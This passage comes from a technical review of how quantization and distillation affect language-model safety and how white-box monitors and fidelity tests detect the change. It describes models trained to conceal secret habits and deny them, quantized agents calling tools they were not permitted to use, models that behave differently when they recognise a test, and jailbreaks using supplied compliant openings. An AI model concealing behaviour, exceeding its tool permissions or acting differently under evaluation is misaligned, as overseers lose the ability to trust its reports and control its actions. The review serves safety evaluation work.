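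Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, ran a similar comparison with XSTest monitors on two sizes of Qwen2.5. These are the changes in AUC for ordinary monitors, multiplied by 100 and averaged over six layers:

| Model | 8-bit | 4-bit | LoRA or QLoRA training on refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | −2.3 | −3.6 | −8.0 to −9.8 |
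| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.3 | −0.2 | −4.8 to −8.1 |

Further training again did far more harm, but quantization alone made the 3B model's monitors noticeably worse. Bakker and Louizos reduced this loss to at most 0.4 points with a different kind of monitor. It measures how similar the activations are to those for a fixed set of example prompts, and uses these similarities from several layers in place of the activations themselves.

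These results suggest that a monitor trained on the developer's original model may not work on a downloaded community build if the build's maker fine-tuned the model before quantizing it. Quantization alone would probably have little effect on the monitor's performance.

AUC also doesn't depend on the fixed threshold above which a deployed monitor raises an alarm. Suppose scores for harmless prompts average 0 and scores for harmful ones average 3, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 2. The monitor catches 84% of harmful prompts. If quantization lowers every score by 1, the AUC stays the same, but the monitor now catches only 50%. A tester should therefore compare alarm rates at the threshold the product uses.

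### Changed verdicts behind steady accuracy

Like a model's benchmark score, a monitor's accuracy can stay the same even when results on individual prompts change. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured this in monitors for disturbances much smaller than 4-bit rounding. Khatri varied only the number format (16 or 32 bits) and the batch size (how many prompts the software processes at once), without quantizing the weights to 8 or 4 bits. Batch size affects the order in which a chip adds numbers, and so how it rounds them.

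When the monitor used activations from the end of the prompt, 0.08% of its verdicts changed, about twice the average change in accuracy (0.04 points). When it used activations from the twentieth token of the reply, 2.76% of verdicts changed but accuracy moved by only 0.31 points, so accuracy understated the change by a factor of about nine. About as many verdicts changed in one direction as in the other.

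Most of these verdict changes came from differences in the generated text rather than from the monitor. Tiny numerical differences sometimes changed which token the model chose, and the two runs then produced different replies. At the twentieth token, 12.9% of verdicts changed where the text had diverged, compared with 0.15% where the recorded tokens matched.

Khatri's monitors detected spam and the sentiment of movie reviews, so the percentages may not apply to safety monitors. But quantization changes far more of the text, and most replies in Kaya's study changed even at 8 bits. Many verdicts from a monitor that works on replies could therefore change on a quantized build, even if the monitor is as accurate as before.

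A tester can separate the effect of changed activations from that of changed text by running the original model's replies through both models and comparing the monitor's verdicts. Any difference must come from the activations, because the text is the same. Letting each model write its own replies shows the total change a supervisor would see.

### How strongly a model registers danger

A model might recognize that a request is dangerous and still comply, or it might refuse without distinguishing dangerous requests from harmless ones. Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Alarm*, propose a protocol called JADR that measures recognition separately from the reply. It uses a technique called the Jacobian lens to estimate which words a model's activations make available for it to say:

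word scores = W · norm(J · h).

Here h is the list of activations at one layer after the model has processed the prompt but before it writes anything. The matrix J estimates how a small change at that layer affects the final layer, norm is the model's usual rescaling step, and W turns the result into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

At each layer, the protocol takes the 100 highest-scoring tokens and counts those on a fixed list of safety words, such as "illegal" and "dangerous". It adds up the counts across layers. The main result, SafetyAUC, is the AUC for telling harmful prompts from harmless ones by this count. The researchers used 313 harmful prompts and 320 harmless prompts that sound alarming, and a separate model graded the replies to the harmful prompts:

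| Model | SafetyAUC, 16-bit | SafetyAUC, 4-bit | Harmful replies, 16-bit | Harmful replies, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.895 | 0.854 | 20.4% | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.973 | 0.969 | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.979 | 0.973 | 6.7% | 5.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.975 | 0.975 | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, extra safety training | 0.976 | 0.979 | 34.5% | 32.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, refusal removed | 0.593 | 0.679 | 90.4% | 87.5% |

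At 8 bits, SafetyAUC changed by no more than 0.011 in any model. At 4 bits, it clearly dropped only in Qwen3-1.7B. Recognition partly came back in the model whose refusal mechanism had been deliberately edited out, perhaps because rounding blurred that precise edit.

Prosvirnin and colleagues argue that the protocol can reveal damage before harmful replies increase, which would let developers reject bad builds early, but their data don't include such a case. Qwen3-1.7B's recognition score fell at 4 bits, but the model gave about five fewer harmful replies than before quantization. The drop in recognition could still make the model easier to jailbreak, but the study didn't test this.

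The protocol also counts words associated with compliance, such as "sure" and "step", and the researchers call a rise in these words on harmful prompts the main vulnerability of quantized models. The measure rose in the 4-bit builds of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, again without more harmful replies. It is also hard to interpret because polite refusals use some of the same words. Gemma scored fairly high on harmful prompts even though it refused 95.8% of them.

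The word list contains only single tokens, so the protocol also misses danger that a model represents in a phrase or description. The researchers caution that a difference in word counts doesn't show that those activations cause refusal. They recommend comparing each build with its own original instead of requiring a minimum score, and say that a build that passes still needs ordinary safety tests.

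### Tool errors behind a steady score

An AI agent is a model that acts through software tools. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* tested quantized agents on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which the agent tries to resolve a simulated customer's request. It covered ten combinations of model and domain, each with 114 tasks and four attempts per task. Quantizing to 4 bits did not significantly change the success rate in any combination.

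In one of the ten, however, the agent made far more errors along the way. These are the results for Gemma-4-31B as a telecom agent:

| Measure | 16-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 66.7% | 65.4% |
| Share of calls to tools not on the agent's list | 19.5% | 38.3% |
| Failed calls per conversation | 1.45 | 3.64 |
| Conversations that reached the error limit | 5 of 456 | 46 of 456 |

Almost all of the unlisted calls were to the customer's tools, such as the one that switches a phone to airplane mode. The agent confused its role with the customer's, as it often had before quantization.

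The success rate stayed flat because the benchmark allows ten failed calls per conversation. Both versions recovered from failures equally often, so the 4-bit agent could usually make more mistakes and still finish the task. The researchers recalculated the success rates under stricter limits from the same logs, without rerunning the agents. The gap between the versions grew from 1.3 points with ten failed calls allowed to 7.5 with five and 16.7 with two.

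The study attributes the extra errors to small differences in probability between the agent's tools and the customer's. The evidence for this is indirect because the logs don't include token probabilities.

The original model's error rate only roughly indicates how much quantization will increase it. A second Gemma-4 model started with nearly the same share of unlisted calls, 19.3%, but its share rose only to 23.1%, an increase that was not statistically significant. The only other significant increase was in Qwen-3.5-27B, from 0.26% to 1.21%. Large increases in tool errors were therefore the exception in this study, and none of the telecom agents made significantly more tool errors at 8 bits.

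The agent's attempts to use tools without permission are the important result for a supervisor. The benchmark rejected those calls, but a product with looser controls might let some of them through. A fidelity test for agents should therefore count blocked calls as well as completed tasks.

This fault is easy to reduce. When the researchers had the agent diagnose each failed call and showed it the list of available tools again, the 4-bit agent's share of calls to unlisted tools fell to 2.9% and its success rate rose to 71.3%. Software can also restrict the agent to the listed tool names, which would prevent such calls.

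### Readable reasoning and awareness of being tested

None of these studies directly tests whether quantization changes how readable a reasoning model's chain of thought is or how well a model can tell that it is being tested, both of which matter for oversight.

The step-by-step explanations in Wang and colleagues' study come closest to readable reasoning. But ordinary chat models wrote them in answer to short questions, while reasoning models may write thousands of words before they answer. Researchers could test reasoning models directly by giving the original and the build the same misleading hints, then recording how often each model follows a hint and how often its reasoning mentions the hint. They could also check whether people can still follow the reasoning and predict the answer from it.

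Differences in test awareness could distort every other comparison. Suppose a model refuses 98% of harmful requests when it classifies them as tests and 90% when it doesn't. If the original classifies 70% of the test prompts as tests and its build only 20%, their measured refusal rates will be 95.6% and 91.6%. The build would appear to have lost 4 points, even though both refuse 90% in ordinary use, where neither classifies requests as tests. A tester could check for this by giving both models a mix of test prompts and real user requests and comparing how well each distinguishes them.

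## Testing distilled models against a teacher and a starting model

The obvious reference for a quantized model is the original whose weights it approximates. A distilled student can be compared with either the teacher it imitated or the model it was before training. It can match one and differ from the other, so a tester has to decide which comparison to make.

### Choosing the reference

Comparing a student with its teacher shows whether users who switch to the cheaper model get the same behavior. Comparing it with its starting model shows whether distillation damaged safety training the student already had. But neither comparison shows whether the teacher caused a change, because any further training can weaken refusals. Testing that requires a control student trained from the same starting model, with the same prompts and settings, but on answers that people or a neutral model wrote.

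Suppose the starting model complies with 5% of harmful requests, the teacher with 2%, the student with 12% and the control student with 11%. The student is less safe than both the starting model and the teacher, but almost all of the decline in safety came from further training rather than from this teacher. A different teacher probably wouldn't help, but adding refusals to the training data might.

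The six students that DeepSeek distilled from R1 show how much the reference matters. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, compared them with the Instruct models of the same size and family, which their developers had trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. One task was a multiple-choice test on identifying risky content. The other consisted of risky questions that a model should decline, ideally with some constructive guidance. The column for R1 is a new calculation from the study's averages with and without it:

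| Measure (average) | Instruct models | R1 students | R1, the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identified risky content | 76.17% | 74.00% | 71.4% |
| Declined risky questions | 60.65% | 59.36% | 67.6% |
| Gave a responsible reply | 55.58% | 50.65% | 67.2% |
| Gave a harmful reply | 5.58% | 3.13% | 0.7% |

The students refused slightly less often than the Instruct models and gave fewer harmful replies. They refused about 8 points less often than R1 and gave more than four times as many harmful replies. Yet they were better than R1 at identifying risky content, so a model that is better at this doesn't necessarily refuse more often.

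The averages also combine improvements and declines in safety. The smallest Instruct model gave harmful replies to 15.8% of the questions and its R1 counterpart to 7.1%, which accounts for much of the average improvement. Two of the strongest Instruct models, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B, gave no harmful replies, while their R1 counterparts gave harmful replies to 1.3% and 0.9% of the questions. These percentages are consistent with a test of 463 questions, so they amount to only six and four replies. The clearest decline was on discrimination, where all six distilled models did worse than the Instruct models at both identifying risky content and declining to answer.

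According to Yamaguchi and colleagues, DeepSeek trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama student from Llama-3.1-8B and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rather than from the Instruct models used in the comparison. Those two students may therefore have had little refusal training before distillation. Comparing them with the Instruct models is still useful to someone choosing between an R1 student and an ordinary chat model of the same size, but it can't show what distillation removed.

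### How students lose refusals

Many distillation datasets contain almost nothing that a model should refuse. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten et al., 2025) describes an open dataset of 114,000 questions with R1's answers. About 89,000 of the questions are on math, 20,000 on code and 4,000 on science, and 1,000 are puzzles. To design a later version, the researchers ran more than 1,000 experiments and kept the choices that gave the best average score on math, code and science benchmarks. If one of those choices had made the student refuse fewer harmful requests, the benchmark scores would not have shown it.

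Developers also don't always repeat the teacher's safety training on the student. DeepSeek documents no safety training for the R1 students. Qwen3-8B learned from the outputs of its teacher, Qwen3-235B-A22B, without going through any of the teacher's reinforcement learning stages. Skipping those stages doesn't have to remove refusals, since Qwen3-8B still refused more readily than the R1 students in Yamaguchi and colleagues' tests.

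The R1 students seem to have learned some of their refusal behavior from R1's text. The opening sentences that made the Llama student refuse or comply with a request about identity theft had broadly similar effects on the Qwen student, even though the two started from different models.

Finally, further training can weaken the refusals a student already has, even if the training data are harmless. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) trained three small Instruct models on Dolly, a set of about 15,000 ordinary instructions with human-written answers. The training objective gave equal weight to matching those answers and matching the token probabilities of a larger model from the same family. The researchers also trained students on the human-written answers alone, which provides a good control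 for the effect of matching the larger model.

They repeated the training in two formats. The chat format includes the special markers that separate the user's turn from the model's, and the plain format leaves them out. All the models then took the tests in chat format. These are the shares of harmful requests that led to a harmful reply on SORRY-Bench and on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests:

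| Student and test | Before training | No teacher, chat format | Teacher, chat format | Teacher, plain format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 28.7% | 30.9% | 27.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, HarmBench | 12.2% | 22.5% | 39.8% | 29.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 53.2% | 51.4% | 19.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B, HarmBench | 11.6% | 13.3% | 19.6% | 14.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 41.7% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
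| Qwen2.5-3B, HarmBench | 17.7% | 31.9% | 30.8% | 17.8% |

In chat format, distillation raised the rate of harmful replies in every row. But in four of the six rows, the students trained without a teacher were within about 2 points of the distilled ones, so most of the increase in those rows came from training on Dolly, not from imitating a teacher. In the other two rows, the HarmBench results for Llama and Gemma, imitating the teacher seems to have added about 17 points for Llama and 6 for Gemma.

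Budathoki and colleagues suggest distilling in plain format and deploying the student in chat format, since the plain-format students usually lost less safety. But these students also learned less, improving by 1.3 to 4.9 points in overlap with reference answers, compared with 6.5 to 9.2 points for the chat-format students. Part of their safety also depended on the test format. Without the chat markers, their rate of harmful replies on SORRY-Bench was 12.7 to 21.1 percentage points higher than that of their starting models under the same conditions. Anyone who downloads a student can leave out the markers, so a test should cover both formats.

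The study's results suggest that the combination of formats matters more than the student's format, which the study names as the main cause of the damage. In Llama and Gemma, using the chat format for only the student or only the teacher changed the rates by less than 3 points. Gemma did much better on SORRY-Bench with a plain-format teacher (18.3%) than with no teacher (53.2%), so a mismatched teacher may have kept the student from changing much.

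Distillation can also change a student's internals far more than quantization changes a model's. After training in chat format, the refusal direction had a cosine similarity of 0.53 to 0.75 with the direction before training, while the similarity stayed above 0.97 in Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ builds. The Llama student trained in plain format kept a similarity of 0.97, but its HarmBench rate still rose from 12.2% to 29.8%.

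### Training on refusals can backfire

Adding a safe teacher's replies to harmful prompts seems an obvious remedy. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, tried this with OpenAI's o1-mini as the teacher. It answered about 28,000 prompts in ten languages from XSafety, and three students trained on its replies. The researchers then tested the students on 3,150 prompts from another multilingual set, MultiJail, with GPT-4o as the judge. On that test the teacher gave unsafe replies to only 3.1% of the prompts, but all three students became less safe:

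| Student | Before training | Trained on all replies | Trained on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

The increase for Llama was not statistically significant. The other two increases were significant, and they persisted when the researchers repeated the training with different random seeds. Gemma's rate averaged 19.7% across those runs, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points.

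The most likely cause is the one-third of the teacher's replies that another model classified as "boundary" cases. These replies were safe but engaged with the sensitive subject, for example by discussing a controversial historical event. A small student may learn from them to engage with sensitive requests without learning where the teacher stops. Training only on simple refusals made Llama and Qwen safer than they were at the start and roughly halved Gemma's rate. But the study did not test removing the same number of replies at random, so the smaller training set could explain part of the improvement. It also didn't test whether students trained only on refusals began to decline harmless requests.

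Both versions of the training made the students worse at math. Llama's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 70.4% to 62.6% after training on all the replies, and to 61.5% after training on only the simple refusals. Filtering therefore reduced the safety problem but did not prevent the broader loss of ability.

A student can also become more dangerous because training makes it more capable. After training on data that included neither Swahili nor Javanese, Qwen3-8B gave fewer unintelligible or irrelevant replies in those languages, and its share of unsafe replies rose by about as much. Testers should therefore count unusable replies separately from refusals. Otherwise, a starting model can look safe merely because it cannot write a coherent answer.

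### Traits that pass through unrelated text

A student can pick up habits that don't appear in its training text. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this effect and called it subliminal learning. In one experiment, a teacher told to prefer owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a student trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too.

*Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a theorem by Cloud and colleagues. If a student and its teacher share a starting model, one small enough training step on anything the teacher writes, whatever the subject, moves the student's weights toward the teacher's.

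A simple model shows why. Suppose a model's output is w · x, where w is its list of weights and x is the input. The student still has the starting weights w, while the teacher has w + d. Their outputs differ by d · x, and a small training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by η(d · x)x, where η is the step size. To see how much of this change points toward the teacher, multiply it by d:

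d · [η(d · x)x] = η(d · x)².

A square is never negative, so no input can push the student away from the teacher. But the theorem covers only a single small step, and it doesn't establish how far the student will move or which of the teacher's behaviors it will pick up.

König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, measured how much of a loss of refusal passes to a student in practice. They weakened the teacher's refusals by subtracting a multiple of its refusal direction from its activations, then had it answer up to 1,000 harmless prompts. A student from the same model family trained on the answers. A control student trained on the unaltered teacher's answers to the same prompts. The transfer ratio is

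τ = (student's rate − control student's rate) / (altered teacher's rate − unaltered teacher's rate),

where each rate is the share of 100 harmful prompts that led to an unsafe reply. A ratio of 0 means that none of the teacher's loss reached the student, and 1 means that all of it did.

| Strength of the alteration | Qwen2.5-7B teacher | Student | τ | Llama-2-7B teacher | Student | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
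| None | 4% | 6% | – | 1% | 2% | – |
| 0.10 | 23% | 12% | 0.32 | 14% | 1% | −0.08 |
| 0.15 | 59% | 25% | 0.35 | 45% | 5% | 0.07 |
| 0.20 | 83% | 41% | 0.44 | 94% | 25% | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 92% | 60% | 0.61 | 97% | 33% | 0.32 |

In Qwen, the transfer grew steadily as the teacher became less safe, but in Llama there was almost none until the teacher had lost nearly all its refusals. The individual ratios are imprecise because each rate comes from only 100 prompts and one judge. For example, the 95% interval for the Qwen student's 60% is about 50% to 69%.

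The control students gave unsafe replies to only 2% and 6% of the prompts, so ordinary training on harmless answers can't explain the rates of 33% and 60%. But the transfer may not have been entirely hidden, because a teacher with weakened refusals might also answer harmless questions in a noticeably more compliant style, which a student could copy.

### A student that reveals its teacher's habit

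Hidden transfer can also help testers. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, used it to expose habits that a teacher had learned to conceal. The teachers were 14 versions of Llama-3.3-70B from a test suite called AuditBench. Each had a secret habit, such as subtly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and had gone through training to deny it. The researchers distilled each teacher's answers to ordinary chat prompts into a fresh copy of Llama-3.3-70B. They then asked teachers and students questions such as what made them different from other AI assistants:

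| System prompt during questioning | Teachers that revealed the habit | Students that revealed the habit |
|---|---|---|
| Fictional assistant's identity | 4% | 16% |
| Request to be honest | 7% | 40% |
| Direct question about hidden behavior | 22% | 65% |

These figures are average shares of answers, not shares of models. The students' figures come from the point in training with the highest rate, which inflates them somewhat, but this choice can't explain the whole gap. When a teacher without a secret habit went through the same procedure, its student's highest rate was at most 1.5% for 12 of the 14 habits, even with the direct question. It was 16.5% for the other two, largely because the question prompted the model to invent a similar goal.

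Prasanna and colleagues suggest that the students learned the habit faster than they learned to conceal it. In several cases, the rate rose early in training and then fell, as expected if they learned concealment later. The extra answers also helped an auditor who didn't know what to look for. Given three of a student's answers to the direct question, Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified at least the topic of the habit 78% of the time, compared with 38% for the teachers' answers.

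Sharing a starting model with the teachers made a large difference. The much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same data, had a rate of only 18% under the direct question, below the teachers' 22%. Llama-3.1-70B, which shares the teachers' initial training but not all of their later training, reached 63%. The method also worked poorly on teachers that had learned concealment in a different way, raising the rate only from 0.3% to 7%. Failing to find hidden behavior in a student is therefore weak evidence that its teacher has none.

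### Why filtering the data cannot replace a test

Much of the damage described above came from harmless text, which a filter for dangerous content would not remove. Dolly's ordinary instructions weakened refusals, and so did many of o1-mini's safe replies.

Filtering the training data can also miss hidden traits. Prasanna and colleagues used a model to flag every training example that showed the teacher's secret habit, then trained new students without those examples. These students revealed the habit about as often as students trained on all the examples. One teacher's habit was to become more cheerful as a conversation went on, which a single reply can't show. Its students still described that habit in more than 80% of their answers to the direct question.

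A separate experiment in the same study shows that simple traits can pass between different families of models. A Qwen3 teacher instructed to love a particular animal answered math problems and chat prompts. The researchers removed any answer that mentioned the animal or used related words, and any that another model flagged. A Llama student trained on the rest still named that animal as its favorite 34% of the time. So a tester can't rule out hidden transfer just because the student and teacher have different starting models.

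Some changes to the training reduce such transfer. Training on 1,000 examples 16 times, instead of 16,000 examples once, cut the rate from 34% to 2% without lowering the student's math score. The researchers don't know why this works or whether it would stop a more complex trait. Telling the student during training that it loves the animal also helped, because the training then put less pressure on the student to acquire the preference. But the developer has to know which trait to name.

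Egan and colleagues propose a way to look for an unknown trait. A developer has the teacher write several datasets on different subjects and trains a separate copy of the same starting model on each. A hidden trait should change the weights in nearly the same way every time, whereas the changes that teach a skill should vary with the subject. The method therefore looks for the direction

û ∝ S⁻¹Δ̄,

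where Δ̄ is the average change in the weights and S is the covariance matrix of the changes across datasets.

Suppose four datasets change the weights by 0.9, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.1 in the direction of a trait and by 2, 2, 6 and 6 in the direction of a skill. The average change is 1 for the trait and 4 for the skill, so averaging alone would mostly pick out the skill. The variances are 0.01 and 4, so dividing each average by the corresponding variance gives 100 for the trait and 1 for the skill, which makes the trait dominate. The developer can then exaggerate the change in the trait direction and see which topics start to appear in the model's output.

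In tests on Qwen2.5-7B, the method found animal preferences without any labels and could suppress them with little effect on the tasks. However, it always returns some direction, even if there is no trait to find, so someone still has to test what that direction does to the model's behavior.

### Distillation designed to preserve safety

Distillation can also keep or strengthen refusals if its training data and objective address them. In the WildJailbreak experiment by Strauss and colleagues, for example, the token-by-token objectives made the student refuse more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones. This is better than a general increase in caution, which would also raise refusals of harmless requests.

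The choice of objective may matter more if the student has almost stopped refusing. Suppose the teacher gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.9 and the student gives it 0.001, with the rest going to "Sure" in both models. With the teacher's distribution first in the KL divergence, the training signal that raises the student's score for "Sorry" is P − Q, or 0.899. With the student's distribution first, it is

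Q · [log(P/Q) + KL(student ‖ teacher)] ≈ 0.001 · (6.80 + 2.29) ≈ 0.009,

about a hundred times smaller. Strauss and colleagues confirmed this difference in speed on a coding task where the student had to learn unfamiliar function names, not on lost refusals. Their refusal experiment worked with either order.

Li, An and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSteer*, made a safety teacher out of the student itself by adding the refusal direction to its activations. The student then generated replies to 100 harmful requests and learned to match this teacher's probabilities, but only for 50 tokens closely associated with refusal. Limiting the training to those tokens was meant to leave other abilities alone. These are the average results on seven sets of harmful requests and five tests of general ability:

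| Model | Harmful replies before | Harmful replies after | General ability before | General ability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.87% | 0.91% | 71.7 | 71.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.59% | 1.48% | 68.9 | 69.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.26% | 4.06% | 63.6 | 62.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.75% | 3.54% | 63.6 | 63.2 |

The method worked well on the Qwen models but did little for Llama-3-8B. More than half of Qwen2.5-7B's improvement came from SORRY-Bench, where harmful replies fell from 19.3% to 7.3%. The tests of general ability cover subjects such as math, coding and everyday instructions, so they don't measure whether the models also began refusing harmless requests that sound alarming.

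Developers can also restore refusals after distillation. Zhang, Lei and colleagues gave the six R1 students further training on about 50,000 examples that combined safety instructions with step-by-step reasoning. The students then declined 66.9% of risky questions, up from 59.4% and close to R1's own 67.6%, and their harmful replies fell from 3.1% to 1.6%. Math scores changed by anywhere from a 3.1-point loss to a 1.1-point gain, and coding scores fell slightly. The study did not measure how often the models refused harmless requests, so some of the improvement could come from the models becoming more cautious in general.

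Matching a reference is not always the goal for students like these. SafeSteer's teacher refuses harmless requests as well as harmful ones, so a student that matched it perfectly would be useless. The student should refuse harmless requests no more often than the starting model does, and be at least as safe as that model on harmful ones.

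## Using several judges and many prompts as in a multi-reader study

When Kaya supplied a compliant opening for harmful requests, the 4-bit build of Qwen2.5-3B gave harmful replies more often than the original model. The size of the increase depended on who labeled the replies. It was 6.2 percentage points according to the main judge, 11.0 according to a second model and 19.4 according to Kaya's own labels.

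Radiologists also disagree about what they see. The standard way to handle this is to have several readers interpret the same cases under both conditions, then treat the readers and the cases as sources of uncertainty in the analysis.

### Why radiologists read the same cases

The measured difference between two kinds of image depends on the patients in the study, since some tumors are harder to see than others. It also depends on the readers, who differ in skill and in how they respond to each kind of image. One radiologist may lose little accuracy on a smoothed image while another, used to judging fine texture, loses a lot. If every reader sees every case in both kinds of image, differences in difficulty and skill affect both results and largely cancel. Differences in how readers respond to the change in image remain, and a study with one reader can't detect them.

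Herts, Schreiner and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of obesity on ability to lower exposure*, used this design to study lower X-ray exposure in CT. Two senior radiologists, two junior ones and two trainees each rated 630 images of an artificial abdomen with simulated liver lesions. In the larger version of the abdomen, with conventional reconstruction, the average AUC was 0.916 at full exposure, 0.910 with a third less and 0.779 with two thirds less. The same six people read all the images, so differences in skill can't explain the drop. The researchers also rotated the lesions between scans so that readers couldn't rely on remembering the lesions' positions.

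FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) recommends multi-reader multi-case studies for software that marks possible abnormalities on medical images. The readers should represent the product's intended users, and the confidence intervals should account for variation among both readers and cases. If readers see the same cases twice, at least four weeks should pass between sessions. The guidance isn't binding, and it doesn't cover most basic image-processing software.

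### The Obuchowski–Rockette model

The two most common ways to analyze multi-reader studies come from Dorfman, Berbaum and Metz (1992) and from Obuchowski and Rockette (1995). Hillis and Schartz (2018) explain in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* that later work unified the two methods, with the first as a special case of the second.

The Dorfman–Berbaum–Metz method leaves out one case at a time and recalculates each reader's AUC. This gives a "pseudovalue" for each case,

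pseudovalue = N · (AUC with all N cases) − (N − 1) · (AUC without this case),

which represents the case's contribution to the result. An analysis of variance then separates the effects of condition, reader and case. *Effect of Image Enhancement Filters on the Detection of Periapical Radiolucent Lesions*, a recent study of dental X-rays, did this with 56 cases and three versions of each image.

Obuchowski and Rockette model each reader's AUC directly. For reader j under condition i, the estimated AUC is

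θ̂ᵢⱼ = μ + τᵢ + Rⱼ + (τR)ᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼ.

Here μ is the overall average, τᵢ is the effect of the condition, and Rⱼ is how much better or worse the reader is than average. The interaction (τR)ᵢⱼ is the reader's particular response to that condition. The error εᵢⱼ comes from the choice of cases and from readers' inconsistency when they see the same image twice.

These errors are correlated because all the readers see the same cases. An unusually hard set of patients lowers everyone's AUC. The model therefore has three covariances:

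| Covariance | Reader | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Cov₁ | Same | Different |
| Cov₂ | Different | Same |
| Cov₃ | Different | Different |

Cov₂ is larger than Cov₃ when readers tend to make the same mistakes on the same version of an image, beyond what the difficulty of the patient's case would cause.

To test whether the two conditions differ, the method calculates

F = MS(T) / [MS(T×R) + r · max(Cov₂ − Cov₃, 0)],

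where r is the number of readers and the covariances are estimates. With two conditions, MS(T) is r/2 times the squared difference between the average AUCs. MS(T×R) is half the variance of that difference from reader to reader. A large F means that the average difference is large compared with what variation among readers and cases would produce by chance. The cutoff comes from an F distribution with 1 and df₂ degrees of freedom, where df₂ is r − 1 times the square of the ratio of the whole denominator to MS(T×R).

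The model also shows what more readers and more cases can each achieve. The variance of the average difference is

(2/r) · [σ²_TR + σ²_ε − Cov₁ + (r − 1)(Cov₂ − Cov₃)],

where σ²_TR is the variance of the interaction and σ²_ε the variance of the error. More cases shrink the error and the covariances but leave σ²_TR unchanged. More readers reduce the effect of σ²_TR, but even an unlimited number would leave a variance of 2(Cov₂ − Cov₃), because they would all be reading the same cases.

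Hillis and Schartz illustrate this with a study in which five radiologists looked for tears in the aorta on two kinds of MRI display. They calculated how many patients a similar study would need for an 80% chance of detecting an AUC difference of 0.05. It would need 170 patients with six readers and 213 with five. With three readers, even 2,000 patients would not be enough.

### These readers or readers in general

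In that study of 114 patients, the average AUC was 0.941 with one display and 0.897 with the other. The analysis that treats the five radiologists as a sample from a larger population gives a p-value of 0.052 and a 95% interval for the difference of about 0 to 0.088. This result falls just short of showing that radiologists in general do better with the first display.

A narrower question is whether these five radiologists do better with it on patients in general. The analysis then treats the readers as fixed and uses

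χ² = MS(T) / [σ²_ε − Cov₁ + (r − 1) · max(Cov₂ − Cov₃, 0)].

The published estimates give a ratio of 0.00484 / 0.00088, or about 5.5, and a p-value of about 0.02. So the same data are good evidence about these five people but not quite enough to draw a conclusion about their profession.

Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers, and preferably more, for conclusions about readers in general. If there are fewer, they advise treating the readers as fixed. They also want researchers to state which population their conclusion covers, which many fail to do.

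### Original and build as the two conditions

In a fidelity test, the original and the build are the two conditions, the judges are the readers and the prompts are the cases. Each judge labels both models' replies to every prompt. If the outcome is the rate of harmful replies, the pseudovalue for a prompt is the label given to the reply, 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless.

A judge that is strict with every reply raises both models' rates and may leave the difference between them unchanged. The interaction between judge and model matters more. For example, if a compressed model starts adding warnings to harmful answers, a judge that counts a warning as a refusal will report an improvement that other judges don't report.

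Cov₂ − Cov₃ also has a counterpart here, because all the judges read the same replies. If a build happens to comply with a few extra prompts because of ordinary churn, every judge will count them. Adding prompts can correct for this, but adding judges can't.

These are the shifts that Kaya found with the opening supplied, in percentage points:

| Source of the labels | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
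|---|---|---|---|
| Main judge | +6.2 | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| Llama Guard | +11.0 | +1.8 | −1.4 |
| Kaya | +19.4 | +0.7 | −4.0 |

All three sources show a clear increase in Qwen2.5-3B and no significant change in the other two models. For Qwen2.5-3B, the 95% intervals are +2.8 to +9.8 for the main judge, +7.3 to +14.9 for Llama Guard and +6.0 to +33.4 for Kaya's labels. Each interval excludes zero but reflects only the uncertainty for one source of labels.

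The average shift across the three sources is 12.2 points, with a standard deviation of 6.7. If we treat the sources as a random sample of judges reading these same 562 prompts, the 95% interval for the average shift runs from −4.4 to +28.8. The increase is well supported for each of these sources, but we can't tell from three results this far apart what judges in general would find.

The sources also measured partly different things. The main judge, Qwen2.5-14B, classified replies by whether they did what the prompt asked, whereas Llama Guard classified them by whether they were unsafe. Kaya used the same categories as the main judge but applied them differently to unfinished replies. The software cut replies off at 128 tokens, and 85% of the 4-bit build's replies reached that limit, many of them soon after they began to comply. The main judge tended to call a reply harmful only if it already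 contained the harmful content, while Kaya also counted replies that had clearly begun to deliver it. The two disagreed on 27.9% of the cut-off replies and 12.9% of the others.

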